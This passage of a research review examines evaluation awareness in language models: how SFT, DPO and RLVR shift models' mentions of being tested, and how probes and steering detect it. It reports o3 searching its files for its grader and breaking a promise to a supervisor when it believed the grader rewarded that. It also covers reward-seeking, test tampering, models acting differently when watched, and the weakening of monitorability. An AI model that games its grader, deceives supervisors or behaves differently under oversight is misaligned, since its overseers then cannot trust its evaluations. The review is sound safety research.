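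Imitation also explains the rise in SFT well. Bharadwaj and Kirk took 6,735 safety-related prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data and compared the training responses in the two sets. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the SFT responses, and 21% of them mentioned the possibility of a test. A model that learns to reproduce these responses will learn to make the same remarks, whether or not they are useful.

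Some of the remarks show less self-knowledge than the term "evaluation awareness" suggests. For example, the count included reasoning that a user might be testing the AI's boundaries. A reader pointed out that suspecting a user of trying to get round the rules is different from suspecting that a developer has staged the whole conversation. A model with very little self-knowledge could reasonably suspect the user when it receives any harmful request.

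### Why removing the examples may not work

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted trait is a surprisingly poor way to prevent it. They studied three such traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had been through SFT only. One was confusion about the date, which is a failure of self-location. By combining parts of Gemini's and Olmo's training, they traced the date confusion largely to the "teacher", the model that had written the SFT responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, while deleting the prompts did not. The remaining responses evidently carried the trait in some form that the researchers couldn't identify.

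This complicates a finding from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a short training run meant to make a model more honest. The researchers removed every example that showed evaluation awareness, but awareness still increased during the run. Hobbhahn takes this as a sign that awareness will arise by default wherever developers train modern models with reinforcement learning. He may be right, but the remaining examples could also have passed the trait on, as happened in Engels and Nanda's experiments. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the run with examples from a teacher model that rarely shows evaluation awareness.

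### The dispute over DPO

The fall at the DPO stage is harder to explain. In the DPO data, 8% of the preferred responses mentioned a possible test, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because even the preferred responses contained fewer such remarks than the SFT responses did. Readers objected that DPO doesn't simply imitate the preferred responses. It learns from the difference between the two responses in each pair. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the loss is

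−log σ(k[log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]),

where π is the probability the model gives a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before DPO, k is a positive constant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose that DPO could change only how often the model mentions a test. Pairs in which both responses mention one, or neither does, would then have no effect. If a share a of preferred responses and a share b of rejected ones mention a test, independently of each other, the loss is lowest when the log-odds of a mention have risen by

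(1/k) ln[a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))].

This is positive whenever a is greater than b. With the actual figures, about 79 in every 1,000 pairs would have a mention only in the preferred response and 15 would have one only in the rejected response, so DPO should have made mentions more common. The formula doesn't use the 21% figure from the SFT data.

The objection shows that the original explanation is incomplete, but the simplified model is also wrong about the result, since the rate fell. DPO changes the probability of whole responses, so mentions of tests can become more or less common as other features change. For instance, the language model may have mentioned possible tests mostly in hesitant passages, and DPO may have made it less hesitant. The fall would then be a by-product, as a rise can be, but nobody has tested this explanation. DPO had a similarly broad effect in Fornasiere and colleagues'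 experiments, where it made a related version of Olmo less likely to answer yes.

### What Olmo represents and what it says

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside the network as well as at its answers. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the probe could separate real conversations from the questions in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty.

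The probe could already do this in the pretrained versions of Olmo 3. It did better after SFT, and its performance changed little after that. The direction it used was almost identical after SFT, DPO and RLVR, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 would mean the same direction). The similarity between the pretrained version and the later ones was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger.

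This is weaker evidence of evaluation awareness than it sounds, because a network can learn to tell exam-like text from conversation just by predicting text. The researchers also judged each model by its best layer, and in some layers of the Olmo models the probe did worse than chance.

Heidari and colleagues collected three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. A judge model scored each answer for evaluation awareness from 0 (no sign) to 3 (the tested model adapts its behaviour to the test). The table shows the share of answers that scored above 0.

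| Version | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After RLVR | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Both studies found a rise with SFT and another with RLVR. In the larger model, the RLVR rise was about 1.6-fold, close to Bharadwaj and Kirk's average. But DPO produced only a modest fall in the smaller model and no fall in the larger one, which is the size Bharadwaj and Kirk studied.

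Nearly all the scores above 0 were 1s, which the judge gave for weak or ambiguous signs. Scores of 2 or 3 were more common in the pretrained 32B model (about 16 of 3,000 answers) than in the finished one (about four). So on these prompts, later training increased the number of hints of awareness but not the number of clear statements of it.

### Do the prompts explain the disagreement?

The disagreement about DPO is most likely due to different prompts. Bharadwaj and Kirk used harmful requests, and DPO trained Olmo on thousands of preferred and rejected answers to similar prompts. If this training changed how the model reasons about whether to refuse, it could remove remarks about tests when the request is harmful but not when the model is under pressure to lie, as in MASK. Bharadwaj and Kirk's own results show that rates depend heavily on the prompts, because the rates varied a great deal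 even among five safety benchmarks.

The judges also differed. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower score when in doubt, whereas Bharadwaj and Kirk's judge flagged any answer from which it could quote a relevant remark. A strict judge should find fewer cases at every stage, but a large fall would still show up in its scores. If DPO had halved the 32B model's rate, for example, the drop from 3.4% to 1.7% would have been easy to see with 3,000 answers at each stage. The two judges might still have counted different kinds of remark. Since the SFT and DPO versions are public, researchers could settle this fairly easily by giving both sets of prompts to both versions and having both judges score every answer.

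### Explaining the rise during RLVR

Imitation can't directly explain the rise during RLVR, because at that stage the model learns from its own answers. The developers have not released those answers, so Bharadwaj and Kirk couldn't examine them, and the other three explanations remain possible.

One reader of their post suggested how selection might work. Some checking programs accept only a few of the valid ways to write an answer, so the model has to guess which ones will pass. Thinking about the checker would then earn reward, and the habit could spread to other prompts. If so, awareness should grow fastest in models trained with the checkers that are strictest about format. An experimenter could test this by training two copies of a model on the same problems with checkers that differ in strictness.

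A similar increase could be a by-product of longer reasoning. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of mentioning a test in every thousand tokens of reasoning. If its reasoning grows from 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, the chance of at least one mention rises from 9.8% to 14.3%. That is also about a 1.5-fold increase, though the model is no more likely to mention a test in any given thousand tokens.

Reinforcement learning can make a habit more common even when the reward carries no information. *Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math models improved greatly when trained with random rewards, because of a bias in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. The bias amplifies whatever a model already strongly prefers to do, and these models preferred to write their mathematics in the style of code, which happened to correlate with correct answers. This is a poor explanation for Olmo's mentions of tests,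 however, because the Olmo models in those experiments didn't show the effect and Olmo mentions a test in only a minority of answers.

Heidari and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that the model only became more likely to mention tests it could already recognise. From SFT onwards, the direction that separates tests from ordinary use hardly changed, but steering along it affected the models' output more at each successive stage. Later training may therefore have strengthened the connection between recognising a test and mentioning it. However, on individual prompts the probe's reading was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer. The correlation should have been higher if the probe was reading the information that led the model to mention a test.

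Two further results make a count of remarks hard to interpret after RLVR. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that RLVR made Qwen2.5 models more accurate without reliably making their answers depend more on their written reasoning. Remarks about a test could therefore become common without affecting the answers. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that SFT limits how far a model's written reasoning can drift from ordinary language, but RLVR does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when models trained on new kinds of reasoning task. A judge that looks for familiar phrases might then miss the same thought in unfamiliar words, so the true rise could be larger than the measured one.

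### Metagaming in o3

The largest reported rise was in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI's Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tested earlier and later versions of the model from a part of its reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. They used alignment evaluations, which put a model in situations where it might act deceptively or against instructions. The share of answers that contained a statement that the model might be in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment evaluations.

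On tests of engineering ability, this kind of remark stayed at zero throughout, so the model was not calling everything an alignment test. Metagaming as a whole, however, increased on both kinds of test. The model seems to have learned a general habit of thinking about how its work would be judged, which took a different form when the situation looked like a test of its conduct.

The researchers checked whether the model mentioned oversight more often just because it was writing more. In one test, the share of answers with metagaming grew steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so length can't explain the rise in that test. It could still have contributed in other tests.

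The second comparison used two versions of a knowledge test. The researchers told the model that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above a certain threshold in the first version, or below that threshold in the second. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where a high score would prevent deployment. In the second, doing well didn't conflict with being deployed, so the model had less reason to consider what the test was for.

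This result is strong evidence against the idea that o3 had simply come to mention tests more often, since that should have affected both versions. It also fits the condition from the robot example, that tracking a fact is useful only when it changes the best action. But it doesn't prove that training rewarded such reasoning. The knowledge test wasn't part of training, and a model that had become better at reasoning in general might also have become better at noticing the conflict.

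As training went on, the model more often searched its working files for a program that might be grading it. This is stronger evidence that the change went beyond what the model said, because searching takes effort and can only help if the model expects to use what it finds.

Some of the model's vocabulary seems to have come from text. It used the word "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with deception or evaluation, and used it more often than "OpenAI". "Watchers" and "scoreboard" were rare at first, but became more common during training and increasingly referred to some form of oversight outside the story. The researchers noticed this only by reading many answers by hand. Earlier training probably gave the model the idea of an evaluation, while reinforcement learning changed how often the model used that idea and what it called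 it.

Later safety training had mixed effects. Between the end of this run and the released version of o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in one test, barely changed in a second (62.1% to 58.3%) and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a third. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the large fall could mean the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. These rates come from situations designed to create a conflict. In samples of real use, the researchers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agents and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

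Safety training can also produce evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn reports that some of the alignment training Apollo Research did with OpenAI at least doubled it. His understanding is that awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came mostly from alignment training, whereas o3's came from capability training. The two kinds of training may produce different kinds of awareness. A model trained on many staged moral dilemmas can learn to recognise them without developing o3's general focus on grading.

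### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about its grader, which counting remarks can't show. They changed those beliefs and observed whether the model's behaviour changed too.

Researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what the model's grader rewards. They used documents instead of a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise the set-up as a test. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

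One belief isn't enough for a clear result. If a model learns that the grader likes single quotation marks in computer code and starts using them, it may have concluded that users like them too. Each set of documents therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. For example, in one copy the grader preferred single quotes and users preferred double quotes, and in a second copy the preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

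gap = R(grader wants single, users want double) − R(grader wants double, users want single),

where R is how often the copy uses single quotes. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, again before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version to cover three coding style choices and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of the other three authorities grew in the grader's favour during training. The gaps among those three changed much less.

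This comparison is the best feature of the experiment because if later versions of o3 were simply better at absorbing or recalling documents, the other gaps should have grown too. The rise was pronounced on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

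| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and a second honesty test showed the same pattern. So the late version's honesty in these tests depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A change in what the model says aloud would not easily explain this. Imitation is also an unlikely explanation, because reinforcement learning supplied no examples of siding with the grader.

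To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, each to please a different authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method usually identified the right authority, although on three of four tests the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where they could get full reward by altering the tests. In one measure of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b after this training, and from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention the trick these models had learned, so this is fairly direct evidence that rewarding models for exploiting the grader makes them seek reward more generally.

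### Awareness that models don't write down

A reward-seeking model need not mention the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, stresses that a model can think about oversight (metagaming) and then ignore what the grader rewards, or act on what the grader rewards without metagaming.

Højmark and colleagues also describe evidence from Anthropic about awareness that appears only in a model's activations. A monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it received less reward.

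That last result comes closest to a direct test of selection, and it is what we would expect if selection were occurring. But steering can also lower a score by disrupting the network in other ways, so it would help to know how much reward the model lost when steered by the same amount in unrelated directions.

### A failed replication on Olmo 3

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from a single run of one model family, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project from an AI safety training course, repeated the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect.

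The title's answer, "No", is too strong for one null result. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the method needs more adjustment.

There are also good reasons why the two models might really differ. Olmo 3 had been through SFT and DPO before RLVR, whereas the versions of o3 had received no safety training. Reasoning about the graders may also have raised Olmo's reward less than it raised o3's. Researchers with access to both training runs could compare these influences using Trait Selection Decomposition, the framework from Apollo Research and its partners.

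If the null result is right, RLVR made Olmo 3 more likely to mention being tested without making it more likely to side with its grader. Olmo's rise would then more likely be a by-product or a change in what the model puts into words, and selection would remain a better explanation for o3's rise. A researcher could check the null result by first training a copy of Olmo 3 to please its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b. If the same documents produced a large gap in that copy but none in the ordinary model, that would show that the method works and that the difference between Olmo and o3 is real.

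## Whether evaluation awareness guides behaviour

Training can favour evaluation awareness for its usefulness only if the awareness changes what a model does. To count as self-knowledge, it must also concern the model's own situation, not just the style of a prompt. The evidence on both points is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things and call them all evaluation awareness.

### How well models tell tests from ordinary use

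In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The best AUROC was 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. On transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks using tools, the best AUROC was 0.95.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. They chose the questions separately for each model, because wording that works well for one model can leave another near chance. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest in that family. They treat these scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked.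 This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Some of what the models recognised was unrelated to testing. In one experiment, six models judged how closely real conversations with each of them resembled real use. All six rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, although every conversation was real. Which model wrote the answers accounted for 11% of the variation in the judgements.

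The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects the same in ordinary use, because a model that suspected every conversation would reach 100%. Suspicion this common already causes practical problems. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

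### Evidence that awareness changes behaviour

In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues tested whether evaluation awareness has a causal effect on behaviour. They edited models' written reasoning to add or remove statements about being in an evaluation, and this changed how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness made covert misbehaviour more common and adding it made it rarer. This is better evidence than a correlation because only the reasoning changes while the prompt stays the same.

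Steering gave a similar result in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic identified features that had become more active during alignment training, several of which concerned fake, suspicious or fictional content. According to Hobbhahn, steering against some of these features made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. This is close to the removal experiment that would show selection, since training had strengthened the features and weakening them made behaviour worse. However, recognising that something is suspicious is also useful outside tests, and a model that can no longer do so may behave badly because it doesn't notice what is wrong with a request.

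Telling a model that it is in a test can also change its answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' values biased their answers in a task called Donation Bet. When the prompt included a note saying that it was part of an evaluation, the bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. So these models can use this information when someone supplies it, though they may not act on suspicions they form themselves.

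Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom studied spontaneous suspicions in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, which the research company Goodfire published in May 2026. Their study was the first to compare Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1. In Bharadwaj's summary, they concluded that newer open-weight models state their awareness more often, which makes them look safer than they are. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously describes a frequent correlation between stated awareness and safer behaviour.

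Mentioning a test can correlate with refusing even if the mention has no effect on refusal. Suppose a model refuses 95% of blatantly harmful requests and mentions a possible test in half of its answers to them. It refuses 40% of subtly harmful requests and mentions a test in a tenth of its answers to those. If the two types are equally common and the mentions have no effect, the model would still refuse 86% of the requests where it mentioned a test and 60% of the others.

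### Evidence that stated awareness has little effect

Amelie Knecht, Lucas Florin and Thilo Hagendorff avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026), they tested eight open-weight reasoning models on harmful requests, situations that tempt a model to misbehave, moral dilemmas and political statements, with 500 items of each kind.

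Researchers inserted a sentence about being in an evaluation a third of the way through a model's reasoning and let the model continue. For comparison, they inserted other reflective sentences that had nothing to do with tests. Across all the models, the two kinds of sentence led to almost the same answers. Deleting the models' own remarks about being evaluated caused only small shifts. When they left the reasoning alone and compared answers with and without such remarks, the overall difference was at most 3.7 percentage points.

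Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, also found evidence against the idea that models behave well only when watched. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. Adding a statement that a grader would assess the answer reduced this to 13.2%, and adding one that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. A model that behaved better in tests than in real use should have responded to the two statements in opposite ways. Perhaps both made the request seem more serious.

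### Why the results conflict

One likely reason is that the remark about testing came too late to change the answer. When Knecht and colleagues inserted it at the very start of the reasoning, the share of noncommittal answers to political statements rose by 11.3 percentage points, but inserting it a third of the way through had almost no effect. The models seem to have settled on an answer early. An agent with several decisions still to make could act on the remark at the next one.

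Averages can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes the thought that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from the thought that the user is testing its boundaries. A count of remarks would treat the two as the same. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning contained the first thought than when it contained the second. Writing such thoughts into the start of its reasoning shifted compliance in the predicted direction in 10 of 11 cases. Knecht and colleagues used only a few general sentences, which could have missed this distinction. But Qwen3-32B also accounted for most of the effect on harmful requests in their experiments, so it may be unusually sensitive.

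The direction of the effect also varies between models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports that steering several open-weight models towards and away from test awareness changed how readily they complied with harmful requests and went along with stereotypes, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. Nayan and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded more often when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards "evaluation" and less often when they steered it towards "deployment", which is the reverse of the pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The shifts were about 7.5 percentage points, and random steering had no such effect. One possible reason for the difference between models is that some treat a test scenario as fiction, in which their actions can't hurt anyone, while others behave better to make a good impression.

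Knecht and colleagues also had little room to find an improvement, because the models they tested already gave few harmful or misaligned answers. Deleting a remark may not remove the belief behind it. The models often wrote a similar remark again after a deletion, and the researchers sometimes reached their limit of 20 attempts without getting reasoning free of such remarks.

In most open-weight models, remarks about being evaluated most plausibly have little effect on behaviour, at least when the model gives a single answer. Recognising the evaluation may sometimes have a larger effect. If the remarks do have little effect, rewarding good answers would not directly favour them, though they could still become common as a by-product of, for example, more careful reasoning.

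### Awareness that models don't state

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When AISI asked after a conversation whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of conversations in which the model mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only these mentions would have concluded that awareness had declined. But asking afterwards may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the conversation.

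Knowledge from training text may also change a model's behaviour without the model mentioning it. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on information about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer even when they didn't say they were being evaluated. This resembles the experiment in which models answered in German after reading about a chatbot called Pangolin, and it suggests that awareness copied from text can affect what a model does. But reading about safety tests might also make a model more cautious in general. If the models learned to respond specifically to tests, their behaviour should not change on requests that don't look like tests.

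In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams tested more directly whether models act on evaluation awareness they don't state. They used models that researchers had trained to add type hints (notes saying what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The models still added more type hints in tests, by 7.0 percentage points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen model. This shows that a model can act on unstated awareness, but not that models do so without being trained to behave differently in tests.

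A model's statements that it is being tested may still strengthen the effect of evaluation awareness on its behaviour. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a similar model had separate directions for recognising the situation and for choosing how to act. Steering towards recognition made the model behave more as it did in tests, but did not increase its mentions of tests to the same extent. Further interventions suggested that stating its awareness reinforced the change in behaviour. If this holds more widely, editing the reasoning would change behaviour in some cases, as Schoen and colleagues found, but much of the effect would remain.

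Newer models also need to write less to reason. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Suspecting a test takes much less thought than solving a competition problem. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's report, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

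### Do probes detect awareness or a format?

If models don't state their awareness, researchers have to look for it in the activations. They often check whether a probe can separate test prompts from prompts in real use, as in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. But test questions usually have a recognisable format, such as lettered options and an instruction to give a single answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting the format alone.

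In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), Viliana Devbunova tested probes for evaluation awareness on four kinds of prompt: tests and ordinary requests, each in both a benchmark format and a free-form style. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the benchmark format and failed to generalise across the free-form prompts. Nayan and colleagues note that she could recover a real signal about context by training probes on pairs of prompts that separated format from context. So the usual probes are poor evidence of awareness, but the information may still be present in the model.

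Nayan and colleagues used her prompts to test the models' own judgements. On ordinary transcripts, 24 of their 37 models had done better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. When format no longer indicated a prompt's purpose, the best score was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both about chance. These two models correctly labelled more than 90% of the tests in benchmark format, but also called nearly every ordinary request in that format a test.

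The researchers argue that the models' internal representations are more robust than their answers. They trained probes on one set of test questions and tested them on reworded questions that had badly disrupted the models' judgements. The probes still scored at least 0.98. This rules out dependence on exact wording, but the probes may have relied on the questions' subject matter, which rewording doesn't change.

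Donnelly and colleagues gave probes the harder task of predicting whether a model had taken a particular prompt for a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models called X100, which add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model further to use the symbol without mentioning tests in its written reasoning. Researchers could read the symbol as a label for whether the model had taken a prompt for a test, and this label had not been given to the probes.

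The team compared ten probes and two other kinds of tool for reading activations. Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median score of 0.66, and the best versions of the other tools had medians of 0.72 and 0.63. On one of the four sets, all three were close to chance. Montoya and colleagues had more success, with probes that scored 0.81 and 0.71 on their two models. But their probes had to identify the kind of situation, which may be easier than identifying how the model interpreted it. Heidari and colleagues' probe separated tests from conversations well but did little to predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

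### One name for several abilities

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. If all six reflected the same ability, models that scored high on one should have tended to score high on the others. How well a model spotted tests in transcripts had no clear relationship with how well it spotted them when the format gave no clues, or with how well a probe could identify tests from the model's activations.

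In the only strong correlation, models that were better at spotting tests were less affected by how a harmful request was framed (−0.79). This remained after the researchers allowed for model size. If recognising a test makes models adapt, the result is surprising, because the models best at recognising tests should have changed their behaviour most. Perhaps the same fine-tuning improves both recognition and consistent refusal. Within model families, instruction tuning raised scores for spotting tests by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

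*Decomposing and Measuring Evaluation Awareness* (Changling Li and colleagues, 2026) separates how recognisable a test is from how inclined a model is to behave differently when it recognises one. A high rate of awareness could come from a badly disguised test, and a model that recognises every test might still not change its behaviour.

The word "test" is ambiguous. In *EvalDetectBench*, GPT-5.4 read transcripts from two benchmarks built from realistic work. It classed at most 5% of them as evaluations when asked about the motive behind the task, but more than 89% when asked where the transcript came from. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can contain a task that somebody really needed done.

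### Is it a self-model?

An internal state must meet three conditions to count as a self-model. The first, that it carries information, is the easiest to meet. Many models can distinguish evaluations from ordinary use better than chance, and their activations often encode the distinction, although much of this apparent success comes from differences in format.

Some models also meet the second condition, that the system uses the information. Steering and edits to reasoning changed behaviour in several of them, while written remarks had little effect in most open-weight models. But these experiments measured behaviour in evaluations, not reward in training. Recognising a staged dilemma could increase reward during safety training, where the grader rewards good conduct, but would not do so on a mathematics problem whose right answer is the same whether or not anyone is checking.

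The third condition is that the state changes when the model's situation does. No model could distinguish a perfect imitation of real use from real use, so the state need only follow the available evidence. Donnelly and colleagues' model did this when the evidence was explicit. On a set of harmful requests, it produced the symbol 5% of the time by default, 94% when told that it was in an evaluation and never when told that it wasn't. When it was told neither, it relied on exam-like cues. It produced the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and would presumably do the same for a student who pasted in their homework. So most models meet this condition only in part.

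Even a state that passed all three tests might not involve self-location. In measurements like Needham and colleagues', a model judges a transcript, and it could judge one of somebody else's conversation equally well. Donnelly and colleagues' model produced the symbol reliably only after a prompt identified it as an X100, so it may have known about the X100 without knowing that it was one.

A researcher could test for self-location by giving a model the same exam question twice, once to answer and once inside a document that a user wants proofread. A model that only detects the style of exam questions should react the same way to both, whereas a model that represents its own situation should behave as if in a test only when it has to answer the question. Training would not favour the second kind of model if the model had to answer every exam question it was trained on.
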